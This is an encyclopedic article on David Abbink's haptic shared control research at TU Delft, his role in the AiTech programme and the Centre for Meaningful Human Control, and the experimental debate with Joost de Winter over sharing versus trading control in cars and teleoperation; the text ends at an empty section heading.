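# David Abbink's haptic shared control research and its role in TU Delft AiTech

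## Who David Abbink is and how haptic shared control works

David Abbink (born 1977) is a Dutch engineer and professor of haptic human-robot interaction at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. "Haptic" refers to what people sense through touch and force. He has long studied haptic shared control, in which a person and an automatic system both push on the same steering wheel, pedal or joystick, and the position of that control directly steers the machine. The person feels what the automation is doing and can go along with it or push back.

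Abbink has also helped to lead AiTech, a TU Delft research programme on meaningful human control. This is the requirement that humans stay in control of, and morally responsible for, what a system with autonomous functions does. AiTech set out to turn philosophers' existing theory of meaningful human control into something engineers can build and test.

### From a gas pedal to a professorship

Abbink began working on haptic shared control through a three-year Nissan project that started in spring 2002. The project was on a gas pedal that would help drivers keep their distance on the motorway by pushing back as the gap to the car ahead closed. Nissan needed people who understood how a foot and ankle respond to such a force, so it asked TU Delft's biomechanical engineers to join. Abbink had just finished a master's degree in mechanical engineering, during which he also studied philosophy in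 Amsterdam for a year, and he joined the project as a research engineer.

Two colleagues from that project became regular co-authors. Mark Mulder, from Delft's aerospace faculty, worked out which measures of the gap the pedal should convey (distance, relative speed, seconds of headway, time to collision) and how to convert them into a level of hazard. Erwin Boer led the international team, which included Nissan researchers and several American and Canadian universities.

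Abbink's part of the work was to study how the driver's leg responds to the pedal. His doctoral thesis, *Neuromuscular Analysis of Haptic Gas Pedal Feedback during Car Following* (Abbink, 2006), based its analysis on admittance, the displacement that a given force produces. Drivers who distrust the pedal tense opposing muscles against it, so the foot barely moves, while drivers who go along with it let the force lift the foot, partly through spinal reflexes that act faster than any conscious reaction. Abbink reasoned that a good design should get drivers to give way like this, and that engineers could measure whether it did. According to a speaker's biography, HospitalityInside's *Prof. dr. ir. David A. Abbink*, the thesis won the award for best Dutch dissertation in movement sciences.

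Nissan continued to fund projects until 2015, and Boeing funded projects from 2007 to 2011, according to his TU Delft staff page, *Prof.dr.ir. D.A. (David) Abbink*. TU Delft made him full professor in February 2018. He co-founded the university's Cognitive Robotics department, and in November 2023 he took a second post at the Faculty of Industrial Design Engineering, working two days a week at each faculty, according to TU Delft's *Robotics professor, David Abbink to join forces with IDE* (2023). In November 2025 his staff page still listed him as holding the chair in haptic human-robot interaction and leading the Delft Haptics Lab, and in March 2026 he was still publishing from the mechanical engineering faculty.

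Much of his work has moved from cars to workplaces. According to FRAIM's *Who we are*, he started the research centre in spring 2021 with Jaimy Siebel, then director of Delft's robotics workshop RoboHouse. FRAIM studies the future of physical work, with projects in nursing and in baggage handling at Schiphol airport. In June 2024 the Dutch research council NWO gave Abbink the 1.5-million-euro Stevin Prize, chiefly for the impact of his research on society, according to TU Delft's *David Abbink receives Stevin Prize* (2024).

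### AiTech and the Centre for Meaningful Human Control

TU Delft launched AiTech in 2018, according to *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024) by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. Its founders, the computer scientist Inald Lagendijk and the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven, had walked around the campus asking colleagues about the artificial intelligence in their drones, cars and decision-support programs. Most were unsure how it worked or what an error in its input would do. According to TU Delft's *Human control of artificial intelligence*, 2 million euros then went to eight postdocs from four faculties, who would spend two years on the problem. Each applicant had to draw up criteria for human control in one case, find a way to quantify that control, and end with a technical application. Lagendijk said he would be delighted with four or five worked examples.

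TU Delft's news page for AiTech called Abbink a core team member in 2019 and 2020, though he is not among the founders. At the first symposium, on 26 September 2019, he spoke on "Engineering systems under meaningful human control", and Boer followed with a keynote on autonomous vehicles in safety-critical circumstances, according to the programme in TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium*. Abbink explains why he took part in an interview with TU Delft, which dates AiTech's launch to September 2019. When people at parties ask him how society can keep control of robots, he first answers that he studies only "a small part of the problem", and that good interaction between one human and one robot might create the conditions for keeping machines under control. He adds that this hope "isn't satisfactory scientifically speaking", so he was glad of a broader programme.

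Lagendijk was still AiTech's scientific director at the end of 2019. By July 2022 Abbink led the programme, according to the speaker's note in *HCAIS Deep Dive July 2022* (2022). That month AiTech announced a paper setting out four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. In November 2025 the announcement was still the newest item on the programme's news page.

TU Delft opened a Centre for Meaningful Human Control on 1 October 2024. AlgoSoc's launch programme lists Abbink as scientific director and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and Arkady Zgonnikov as co-directors, while TU Delft's *Launch of the Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024) describes all three as directing it together. A research handbook came out at the launch, and Abbink wrote its opening chapter, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (2024), with five co-authors,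 including philosophers. The Centre describes itself in *Meaningful Human Control Center* as consolidating the expertise of AiTech and a separate project on automated driving. AiTech therefore seems to continue mainly within the Centre, although TU Delft still called Abbink AiTech's scientific director in June 2024.

### Sharing control and trading it

Abbink's work builds on a distinction between shared and traded control that Sheridan and Verplank drew in 1978, while working on undersea robots. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) quotes them as writing that sharing control "means that both human and computer are active at the same time", whereas in traded control the computer is active at one time and the human at another. A familiar example of traded control is an aircraft's autopilot, which flies while the pilot watches and takes over when the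 autopilot reaches its limits. Abbink told TU Delft that in such cases people and machines throw control back and forth "like a hot potato".

The 1978 wording is loose, though. A driver who steers while cruise control holds the speed is active at the same time as a computer, yet the two hardly touch each other's work. Other researchers used "shared control" for robots that handled small movements while a human made the plans, or for any task in which automatic aids enriched what the operator saw. Abbink and his six co-authors, who between them worked on cars, surgical robots, brain-controlled wheelchairs and the learning of skills, had run into this confusion at yearly workshops. They proposed something sharper. In shared control, human and robot "are interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle", and the dynamic task they perform is one that either could carry out alone under ideal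 circumstances. ("Robot" here includes any machine that acts physically with some autonomy, so a car with lane-keeping qualifies.)

"Congruently" rules out traded control, in which the human and the machine do not act on the task at the same time. The perception-action cycle is the loop of sensing a situation, acting on it and sensing the result. A lane-departure buzzer falls outside the definition because it helps a driver notice the drift but never turns the wheel, so it supports only perception. Software that recommends a plan and leaves the rest to the user is also excluded. The condition about doing the task alone excludes stability systems in high-performance cars and aircraft that make corrections faster than a human can, since a pilot cannot take over the computer's job if it fails.

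That last condition is the least clear, because Abbink and his co-authors also count exoskeletons and robotic prostheses as shared control, and the wearer of a prosthesis may well be unable to do the task without it. Presumably the phrase "ideal circumstances" is meant to cover such cases.

Haptic shared control is the physical form of shared control. In the standard definition, from Abbink and Mulder's *Neuromuscular Analysis as a Guideline in designing Shared Control* (2010), the human and the automation both exert forces on a control interface, and the position of that interface "remains the direct input to the controlled system". In a car, for example, the angle of the steering wheel is the only steering input.

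### From the road to the hands

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, a paper that reached print in 2012, split the automation's work into two steps.

The automation first uses sensor data to calculate a path and the steering angle needed to follow it. The Delft lane-keeping system did this with a single point 0.7 seconds ahead of the car, computing how far the car would be from its reference line at that moment. The reference line cut corners slightly, as human drivers do. This step isn't specific to shared control, since an ordinary automatic pilot could apply the same steering angle directly to the front wheels.

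The other step converts that angle into a force on the steering wheel. If the wheel is not at the calculated angle, a motor pulls it towards that angle. Griffiths and Gillespie had described the idea in 2005 as virtual springs that tie the steering wheel to a "home" position, which moves as the road bends. (An older approach, Rosenberg's "virtual fixtures" of 1993, pushes the operator away from forbidden zones, which suits surgical robots.) The motor's pull adds to the wheel's normal friction and springiness, so a driver feels it as a change from how the wheel usually handles.

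The driver goes through the same two steps, choosing a steering angle that would follow the intended path and then using the arms to produce the force. Abbink and colleagues made this symmetry their design philosophy, with the motto of mirroring the human. The approach also draws on the earlier gas pedal research on muscles, because people vary their response to a guiding force enormously. They can relax and ignore it, stiffen against it, or actively give way, which amplifies it.

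Separating the steps makes problems easier to diagnose. A driver may fight the wheel because the automation has chosen a path the driver dislikes, or because it holds the car to a good path too forcefully. Reducing the stiffness of the guidance is a poor fix if the path itself is the problem.

### Two springs on one wheel

The central design choice is how hard the automation should pull. Abbink and his co-authors called this the level of haptic authority, meaning how stiffly the automation holds the control interface around the position it has calculated as best. The level can range from zero stiffness, where the driver has full manual control, to very high stiffness, where the automation acts as an autopilot. Haptic authority concerns only the skill of handling one control, so it is much narrower than Sheridan's older "levels of automation", which also cover systems such as power plants.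 Designers had mostly set the level of haptic authority by trial and error.

A simplified static illustration, with invented numbers, shows what the choice does. Treat the driver's arms and the automation as two springs on the same steering wheel. The driver's spring has stiffness Kh and pulls towards the desired angle xdes. The automation's spring has stiffness K, the level of haptic authority, and pulls towards its calculated angle xopt. The wheel comes to rest where the two torques cancel:

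x = (Kh·xdes + K·xopt) / (Kh + K)

So the resting angle is the average of the two targets, weighted by stiffness. Suppose a narrow road bends to the right and a van is coming the other way. The driver aims for 10° to make room, while the automation, which follows the lane, has a target of 4°.

| Situation | Kh (Nm/deg) | K (Nm/deg) | Wheel settles at | Torque from each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
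| Gentle guidance | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8° | 0.4 Nm |
| Automation stiffens | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.2° | 0.96 Nm |
| Driver stiffens as well | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7° | 2.4 Nm |

Under gentle guidance, the driver gets most of the intended steering angle and feels a light tug. Raising K to 0.8 moves the wheel most of the way to the automation's target. A driver who then tenses both arms regains 1.8°, but the two sides now pull against each other six times as hard as at the start, which is what "fighting the system" means physically. Holding the full 10° against the stiff setting would take 4.8 Nm. Abbink and colleagues therefore require haptic shared control to keep its guiding forces below what a human can produce, since otherwise the human could no longer override the automation.

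The formula leaves out the mass, reflexes and delays of real arms, and the fact that a driver who feels resistance may reconsider the angle. It also doesn't account for who is right, which in this example is the driver.

### When the stiffness should change

The argument for letting the automation stiffen as danger grows is based on how much time the driver has left to respond. In his thesis, Abbink defined criticality as the time left to respond before something unwanted happens. If little time remains and the driver has not responded adequately, the driver may have missed the problem. A smooth, temporary rise in stiffness then steers the car towards safety and lets the driver feel the urgency. This behaviour is familiar to drivers because people stiffen their own arms when they need to hold a course. In the first Delft versions, the guidance simply stiffened as the car neared the edge of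 its lane.

The rule depends on having a correct target. When an obstacle suddenly appeared straight ahead and the car could swerve left or right, the Delft group did the reverse and softened the wheel around the straight-ahead angle. In very urgent cases the stiffness could become negative, so that the wheel tended to turn away from the centre, like a ball rolling off the top of a hill, and the driver had to work to keep heading for the obstacle. The driver chose which way to swerve, and the guidance then resumed along that path.

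In these designs the automation changes its own authority, but the driver can also change it. Abbink likes to describe this with a metaphor from his German colleague Frank Flemisch, in which a rider and a horse communicate through the reins. Goodrich and colleagues built the idea into a flight simulator in 2008 with two fixed settings. On loose reins the horse finds its own way, so the automation has a high level of haptic authority and the pilot feels what it does. On tight reins the stiffness drops and the pilot leads. A firm, sustained push on the stick switches the system from loose to tight.

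None of this carries over neatly to the haptic gas pedal Abbink began with. A steering wheel can pull both ways, so an extremely stiff one centres itself on the automation's angle and steers the car regardless of what the driver does, effectively as an autopilot. The gas pedal can only push back against the foot. More stiffness makes it harder to press, but it can never press down for the driver, so an extremely stiff pedal would be unusable.

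### Mixing inputs without the coupling

Some designs combine human and automatic steering in software instead. The computer sends the vehicle a weighted average of the driver's steering angle and its own. In the example of the van on the narrow road, with equal weights, the driver would hold the steering wheel at 10° while the car steered as if the wheel were at 7°. Without force feedback, the driver could not feel the difference. This conflicts with the first design axiom in Abbink and colleagues' topology paper, that each party should perceive directly how the other shapes its intent, without waiting for the vehicle to respond.

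Adding forces does not by itself solve the problem. In a "haptic flight director" that de Stigter and colleagues proposed in 2007, the automatic controller flies the aircraft while the stick is centred. The pilot feels the controller's actions as disturbances, resists them to keep the stick centred, and moves it off centre to add a command. Abbink and colleagues considered this quite different from guidance, in which the human and the automation produce the steering torque together. The pilot cannot tell what the controller is sending to the aircraft, and so has trouble knowing when to disagree. The aircraft's handling also seems to change over time, which they thought likely to erode the pilot's feel for how it flies, though nobody had tested such long-term effects.

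### Four guidelines

The same paper measures haptic shared control against four guidelines, which its authors drew from earlier criticism of automation, above all Donald Norman's demand for continual feedback and Charles Billings's for "human-centered automation". The human operator should:

1. always remain in control, while being able to experience or initiate smooth shifts in authority;
2. receive continuous feedback about what the automation is doing and where its limits lie;
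3. interact with the automation continuously;
4. perform better, work less hard, or both.

The mechanism meets the guideline on remaining in control as long as designers cap the forces, and it provides continuous interaction because the driver and the automation act on the same wheel. The guideline on feedback is harder to meet than the paper suggests. In the spring model, the torque depends on the difference between the driver's steering angle and the automation's, so it is zero when the two match, but also when the automation has silently failed. A driver would notice the failure only on moving the wheel. The spring model also can't establish whether drivers perform better or work less, which requires tests with drivers in simulators and on roads.

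## The case for sharing control, and the experiments behind it

Abbink's case for haptic shared control is mainly about cars that can steer and keep their distance most of the time but still need a driver ready to step in. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) present it in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* as one side of a debate they had been holding in front of students for ten years. De Winter, who works in the same Delft department as Abbink, argues the other side.

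Both start from six pitfalls of automation, which de Winter collected from decades of research. People who supervise a machine can lose track of their surroundings or of the mode the machine is in. Their manual skills may fade without practice. Long stretches of boredom give way to overload when the machine fails. People also adapt their behaviour in ways that use up the safety gain, as ships' crews did by sailing faster once they had radar. Some rely on automation in situations it can't handle (misuse), and others switch off automation that would have helped them (disuse).

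Abbink accepts the whole list. But he blames the decision to trade control, rather than automation as such.

### Why drivers should keep hold of the wheel

The automated cars on sale in 2022 required drivers to stay attentive and take responsibility for any failure. Abbink calls this moral scapegoating because, he argues, traded control makes drivers inattentive. He points to a 2022 experiment by Beckers and colleagues in which people judged a crash that followed a sudden automation failure. The participants blamed the driver rather than the manufacturer or the legislator.

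More warning time would not fully solve the problem. Researchers typically discuss giving drivers 10 to 30 seconds to resume driving, but Abbink expects that even with that much time, drivers would still lose practice and change their behaviour.

Abbink agrees that trading control with an autopilot works for airline pilots. But airlines select their pilots, train them extensively and put two in each cockpit. Pilots also have strict procedures, help from air traffic controllers and, usually, far more time to react. Drivers are mostly amateurs in a less orderly environment, so automation on the road would reach its limits more often and hand control to someone less prepared.

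Abbink makes an exception for emergency braking. It acts only at the last moment, for instance when a collision is 0.8 seconds away, and drivers don't keep accelerating because they trust it to stop the car.

Shared control can use the same automation as traded control. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and a driver who wants something different has to change a setting or take over, which switches the system off. With haptic guidance, the driver pushes against the force and the system stays on. Abbink expects drivers who feel these forces all the time to learn where the automation is weak, and to stay alert and in practice. Their corrections can also update the path that the guidance follows, an approach Scholtens and colleagues described in 2018.

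The drawback of shared control is that drivers can't let go of the wheel and read. Abbink replies that they shouldn't do so under traded control either, as long as they have to catch its failures. He grants that drivers still adapt their behaviour under shared control, for instance by speeding up, but he thinks designers can counter this.

However, he considers traded control the best solution once automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it is active. In 2022 he described Waymo's driverless cars as operating in the less congested parts of some major cities. By November 2026 they were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). His argument doesn't apply to these cars, because they have no driver to hold responsible, but it still applies to any car that relies on its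 driver to catch failures.

### Following a car and keeping a lane

Abbink's first evidence came from the haptic gas pedal, which used the same signals as adaptive cruise control. He reports that it reduced effort, increased the safety margin to the car ahead and let drivers respond faster to automation failures.

The figures for steadiness are less favourable. De Winter and colleagues say a 2008 study by Mulder and colleagues found a modest improvement, but the figures they give show the opposite. The time gap to the car ahead varied slightly more with the pedal (a standard deviation of 0.23) than without it (0.20). De Winter and colleagues may have swapped the two figures. De Winter's own 2008 study also found slightly less steady following with haptic shared control, at 0.49 to 0.55 seconds compared with 0.48 without it.

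The results are clearer for steering. In *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (2005), Griffiths and Gillespie had 11 people steer a simulated car along a winding road at 15 mph. A motor guided the car back towards the centreline with a torque of at most 0.82 Nm. The automation could not detect the obstacles on the centreline, and participants knew that they alone were responsible for avoiding them.

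Each participant drove for five minutes with guidance and five minutes without it, in three situations. One was ordinary driving. In another, the screen stayed blank except for one-second glimpses, which they requested by pressing a key. In the third, they also had to identify which of three loudspeakers had just played a tone.

| Situation | Reduction in distance from centreline | Other benefit | Obstacles hit without guidance | Obstacles hit with guidance |
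|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 30% | not measured | 0.57% | 2.8% |
| Glimpses only | 41% | 29% fewer glimpses | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Locating tones | 38% | 18 ms faster response | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The guidance improved steering and left drivers with spare attention, but they also hit more obstacles. Collisions were still few, with roughly two across the whole group in ordinary driving without guidance and nine or ten with it. The increase during the tone task was small enough to be chance. Griffiths and Gillespie considered the extra collisions a natural consequence of guidance that always pulled towards the line where the obstacles stood.

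Still, the result is awkward for Abbink. These drivers had a hand on the wheel, knew about the automation's blind spot and could easily overpower the system, yet they avoided obstacles less reliably than when they steered alone.

In *Sharing control with haptics* (2012), Mulder, Abbink and Boer tested the Delft lane-keeping guidance on a road with gentle bends. Drivers with guidance stayed closer to the lane centre than drivers without it, and closer than the car did when drivers let go and the guidance steered alone. Abbink concludes that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That seems too strong, because the guiding forces were deliberately small, which made the hands-off condition a weak version of automatic steering. The comparison he presents also doesn't include traded control.

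Haptic guidance often keeps drivers only centimetres closer to the lane centre than manual steering does. In a 2017 study by Melman and colleagues, drivers on a narrow simulated road averaged 7.4 cm from the lane centre with guidance and 8.7 cm without it. On a wider road, Petermeijer and colleagues (2015) found distances of 14 to 16 cm with guidance and 23 cm without it.

### Changing lanes and swerving

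Lane-keeping guidance resists a driver who wants to leave the lane. The guidance could switch off whenever the driver signals, but Abbink and colleagues object that drivers sometimes forget to signal and would lose the support until they switched it back on.

At Delft, Tsoi (2010) instead developed guidance that moves smoothly from one lane's path to the next. The automation starts the lane change when the surroundings allow it and the driver is pushing on the wheel. To drivers, this felt like nudging the car over a small hill, which was less steep if they used the turn indicator. In a simulator experiment, they kept the benefits of lane-keeping support and could change lanes with little effort.

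Della Penna's *Reducing Steering Wheel Stiffness* (2010) addresses the harder case of an obstacle that suddenly appears. The system makes the wheel less stiff by an amount that depends on the time left to choose a side and on the car's speed, heading and position. In the Delft simulator, drivers using it crashed less often than with unassisted steering, used less force and responded at least 100 ms sooner. A car at 100 km/h travels about 2.8 metres in that time. Abbink and colleagues take the quicker response as a sign that drivers were reacting partly through their muscles and reflexes.

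Here the automation had information about the obstacle, whereas in Griffiths and Gillespie's simulator it did not. Together, the two experiments suggest that guidance helps with hazards its sensors detect but is a hindrance with those they miss.

### A silent failure before a bend

Abbink's central claim is that drivers who share control recover better when the automation fails. He relies most on a result from Flemisch and colleagues (2008), who simulated a sensor failure just before a curve, so that the automation stopped steering without warning. According to de Winter and colleagues, all the participants using traded automation went off the road, while those using haptic shared control stayed in their lane. Abbink's explanation is that the drivers using traded automation re-engaged too late, whereas those sharing control had stayed engaged throughout.

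De Winter objects that this scenario requires an unlikely combination of events. The drivers must misunderstand both the system's limits and their own responsibility, and the sensors must fail completely at the worst moment. He argues that such events are rare on real roads and that investigators examine them so engineers can remove the faults, much as incident reporting has allowed in aviation.

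This objection concerns frequency and does not refute the result. Another difficulty is that a person steering entirely by hand would presumably have got round the bend as well, so the study may show the value of keeping drivers' hands on the wheel more than the value of the guiding forces.

### Guiding a robot from a distance

Abbink's group has also tested guidance in teleoperation, where a person controls a remote robot by handling a local device. Nuclear maintenance is a typical use. Engineers usually try to improve these systems by making the forces at the remote end feel more realistic to the operator. In *A Task-Specific Analysis of the Benefit of Haptic Shared Control During Telemanipulation* (2013), Boessenkool, Abbink and colleagues investigated whether guidance would help more than more realistic forces.

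Nine men with no teleoperation experience slid a spanner over a bolt and turned it while watching through a tilted camera. They did the task by hand, through a robot with force feedback, and through the robot without it. The teleoperation device moved only in a plane, so the experiment was far from full-scale remote handling.

Without guidance, using the robot took 1.7 seconds longer than working by hand, or 3.5 seconds longer without force feedback. Guidance saved 1.4 to 3.4 seconds, and it saved the most when there was no force feedback, so guided operators without feedback were about as fast as unguided people working by hand. Guidance also cut deviations from the intended path by 38 to 56%. In 9 to 14% of trials, however, the guidance conflicted with the operator's movements because it was steering toward a different part of the route.

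The guidance in this experiment used an accurate model of the task. Boessenkool and colleagues argued that shared control should cope with poorer information than full automation needs, because it keeps human intelligence in the task. In *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation* (2015), Van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues tested the effects of faulty guidance. Fourteen people inserted a virtual welding tool into a tube with 0.1 mm of clearance. In some trials the guidance was 7.5 or 17.5 mm too high or too low, an error they could not see through the overhead camera.

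The times below add up the mean durations of the task's four stages, averaged over good and poor force feedback.

| Guidance | Time to complete the task |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7 s |
| Accurate | 12.1 s |
| 7.5 mm too high | 12.2 s |
| 7.5 mm too low | 14.6 s |
| 17.5 mm too high | 15.7 s |
| 17.5 mm too low | 21.3 s |

Guidance with a small error was still better than none, as the group had found earlier in *Haptic shared control improves hot cell remote handling despite controller inaccuracies*. Guidance with the largest downward error was clearly worse than none, mainly because the tool jammed in the tube. Van Oosterhout and colleagues report that handling equipment for the ITER fusion reactor can bend 80 mm away from its computer model, and that models updated in real time can still be about 5 mm off. Guidance would probably still help with a 5 mm error.

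The researchers had also expected good force feedback to help operators notice faulty guidance, but found no evidence that it did. Guiding forces and contact forces reach the hand through the same handle, and operators may not have been able to tell them apart. The result weakens Abbink's claim that people can feel where the automation goes wrong, at least for tasks that involve contact.

In a pilot test for the experiment, several operators relied on the guidance physically by resting their arms on it, and it carried about half the arm's weight. The researchers added an upward force to compensate and suspect this force contributed to the jamming.

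### Reducing conflicts

Smisek, Mugge and colleagues (2017), in *Haptic guidance on demand*, give a simple model of why stiff guidance is risky when it may be wrong. If the guidance aims a distance d away from the correct path, the operator ends up off the path by

error = K·d / (K + Kh + Kv)

where K is the stiffness of the guidance, Kh the stiffness of the operator's hand and Kv the strength with which the operator corrects visible errors. If K equals the other two combined, half of the guidance's error ends up in the movement. Stiffer guidance makes this worse. But it helps against an outside push, such as a gust of wind, because the error is then the force of the push divided by the same sum.

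They therefore let operators set the stiffness through their grip. Eight employees of the European Space Agency followed a moving track with guidance that sometimes grew stronger as they squeezed and sometimes grew weaker. Grip control improved tracking compared with no guidance or weak guidance, and reduced the physical effort of coping with disturbances. But a tight grip is ambiguous. People may squeeze harder either because the task has become difficult and they want help, or because they disagree with the guidance and want it to yield.

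Another approach is to adapt the guidance path to the operator. For *The Effect of Online Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control*, a master's thesis that Abbink supervised, De Jonge (2012) had 12 people steer a dot around a narrow course, 20 laps at a time. After each lap, the software moved the guidance path a fifth of the way towards the operator's own route wherever the two were at least 2.5 mm apart. Guiding forces fell by 32 to 35%, and participants felt the system opposed them less. But they were no faster and reported the same workload.

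The drop in force is less impressive than it sounds, because the force depends on the distance between the operator and the path, so moving the path closer reduces it almost automatically. It is more informative that fixed guidance based on each person's own unguided route did not lower the forces. People moved faster with guidance, and de Jonge suggests that this changed the route they preferred.

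In *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (2018), Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues studied two algorithms that adapt the stiffness of a car's steering wheel. Designers usually keep the stiffness constant. High stiffness helps drivers perform better, but it produces strong conflict forces and makes drivers less willing to accept the system.

### What the experiments had not tested

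In their 2012 paper, Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had mostly compared haptic shared control with manual control, not with automation, and had often assumed that the underlying automation was perfect. The later teleoperation work on inaccurate guidance addressed part of this. Ten years later, de Winter and colleagues still knew of only a few studies that had tested sharing and trading control side by side, and cited one from 2010 and one from 2021.

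The larger gap in the evidence concerns long-term use. In 2012 Abbink and his co-authors hypothesized that people can more easily keep their skills, stay aware of the situation and catch automation errors with continuous forces than with alerts, but wrote that "this has not been proven yet". They also said that few experiments had studied trust, overreliance and dependence on the system. By 2022 Abbink was more confident and wrote that continuous engagement avoids deskilling, though he cited no long-term experiment to support this.

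The evidence that traded control causes deskilling is mostly correlational. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), for example, found that long-haul pilots had poorer manual skills than short-haul pilots, presumably because they make fewer landings, but the two groups also flew different aircraft. A proper test would need one group to stop using the automation for a long period while another kept using it, which is hard to arrange. Participants spent about an hour in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment and about 90 minutes in Smisek and colleagues'.

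## The case for trading control, and where the two sides part

In a 2022 debate that he and colleagues published, Joost de Winter argues that the short-term gains of haptic shared control over manual driving are too small to justify it. He also argues that sharing control still allows human error and adds forces that annoy drivers. He would rather automate the whole task wherever possible.

De Winter's main reason for trading control is road deaths. He cites 1.35 million fatal accidents a year worldwide, blames most of them on human errors and violations, and calls it a moral imperative to delegate control where feasible. He also cites Sheridan, who had helped draw the distinction between sharing and trading, and who wrote in 1995 that keeping people in the loop is not always wise because they can be slow and unreliable. Designers exclude the operators of high-speed trains and nuclear power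 plants from the loop in critical situations for that reason. De Winter answers Abbink's comparison to a horse and rider by saying that riding takes considerable skill and may be the most dangerous recreation there is.

### Steadier steering at a higher speed

De Winter finds it ironic that researchers have shown the benefits of shared control in lane-keeping and car-following, where automation already does better than people. If the goal were steadier driving, automation could do these tasks alone. Abbink answers that shared control is meant to keep drivers able to catch failures, and that steadier driving is a bonus.

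The car-following figures in the debate are probably reversed. They seemed to show that the haptic gas pedal made drivers less steady, but in 2011 de Winter and Dodou, in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, listed what appears to be the same experiment among those that found less variation in following distance. If it is the same experiment, the pedal made drivers slightly steadier.

The two opponents together ran an experiment that gives better evidence on the drawbacks of sharing control. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) let 24 people choose their own speed in a simulator, whereas most earlier studies of steering guidance had fixed it. The car was 1.8 metres wide and the lane 2.2 metres, with cones on both sides, leaving 20 cm to spare on each side. Participants were to drive as they normally would while hitting as few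 cones as possible.

Each participant drove manually and with three kinds of guidance. The first was continuous. The second was identical to the first up to 125 km/h but faded to nothing by 130 km/h. The third acted only when the system predicted that the car would be more than 20 cm off centre.

| | By hand | Continuous | Fading at high speed | Only when off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
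| Mean distance from lane centre (m) | 0.087 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Time outside the cones | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Self-reported workload (out of 100) | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |

With continuous guidance, people drove over 7 km/h faster, which gives a car about 15% more energy in a crash. De Winter quotes the speeds and the 1.3 cm improvement in lane position, but leaves out that guided drivers spent less than half as much time outside the cones. That is arguably the more important result on a lane this narrow. Even at the higher speed, guided drivers had more time before they would have crossed the edge of the lane. But the road had no traffic or obstacles, which are what make extra speed dangerous.

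Fading the guidance prevented the speeding, even though 14 of the 24 drivers never went fast enough in that run to feel it fade. They had tried it in practice, and knowing that they would lose the help was apparently enough. This supports Abbink's view that designers can counter behavioural adaptation. De Winter responds that an automatic speed limiter, a form of traded control, would make speeding impossible. That's true, but a car with shared steering could have a limiter too.

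### The pitfalls that sharing inherits

Research on the six automation pitfalls has mostly concerned traded control, but de Winter argues that sharing brings back most of them.

| Pitfall | Why de Winter expects it under shared control |
|---|---|
| Lost situation or mode awareness | The forces can be too weak to feel, so drivers may not know whether the guidance is on |
| Deskilling | Physical guidance can hinder learning, and drivers have to switch between wheels that feel different |
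| Unbalanced workload | Status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings add to the work of driving |
| Behavioural adaptation | Drivers speed up |
| Misuse | Drivers may give way to the forces too readily |
| Disuse | Drivers who dislike the opposing forces switch the system off |

De Winter and Dodou made the argument about misuse in their 2011 paper, and de Winter does not repeat it in 2022. They hypothesized that overreliance would be worse under shared control than under full automation, where the driver at least has the clear job of monitoring the machine. They based this on Abbink's own muscle research, reasoning that a driver who habitually gives way to a guiding force may also follow it when it is wrong.

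De Winter and Dodou gave the example of an obstacle in the middle of the lane while the guidance keeps the car centred. The driver, who has been following the guidance, must suddenly steer against it. They expected this to take more effort and time than steering unaided, and they cited the extra collisions in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment.

De Winter's evidence on disuse comes from cars already on sale. In a 2017 survey by Kidd and colleagues, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance, which applies torque to the wheel, less than adaptive cruise control, and discomfort was one explanation. Software that predicts when a driver wants to change lanes would reduce the conflicts between driver and system, but de Winter expects some to remain because no software can predict intentions perfectly.

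### What guidance does to skill

De Winter's argument about deskilling relies on the guidance hypothesis from research on how people learn movements. According to this hypothesis, extra feedback improves performance while people receive it but leaves them worse off once it stops.

De Winter and Dodou describe a 1994 experiment by Winstein and colleagues in which people learned to move a lever to a target angle without seeing it. For one group, a solid block stopped the lever at the target in 83% of practice trials. The other group had the block in half the trials at first and in 16% by the end. Once the block was gone, the heavily guided group was less accurate, especially after a night's sleep.

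This differs from driving because nobody can push through a solid block, and because the participants were learning a new movement, whereas most drivers already know how to steer. The literature on steering isn't unanimous either. De Winter and Dodou themselves cite a 2008 paper titled "Haptic guidance can enhance motor learning of a steering task". De Winter calls the claim that sharing erodes skill less than trading does "entirely speculative", but his suggestion that it might erode skill more is equally speculative.

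An older experiment suggests that the lost skill might come back quickly. In 1958 Ammons and colleagues had people practise keeping a model plane level and on target, then brought them back after one or two years. They were worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. Someone returning to manual driving on a quiet road may have time to recover like this, but a driver whose guidance fails just before a bend does not.

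In a 2015 simulator study by Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, drivers made dangerous steering oscillations when the guidance failed before a curve, as Melman and colleagues recount. The 32 participants knew that the system might shut down. In the bend after the failure, their maximum distance from the lane centre averaged 0.46 metres when they had steered without guidance throughout, 0.56 metres when they had continuous guidance until the failure, and 0.68 metres when that guidance was twice as strong, though the effect was brief.

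Drivers who share control may, as Abbink says, recover from a silent failure better than drivers who have let the car steer, but they still do worse than if they had never had the guidance. In the same study, guidance that acted only when the car was heading more than half a metre off centre left no clear aftereffect. De Winter and Dodou had recommended this kind of guidance in 2011. Drivers keep to the lane centre less closely with it than with continuous guidance, but in the speeding experiment it reduced the time outside the cones almost as much.

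### An obstacle one second away

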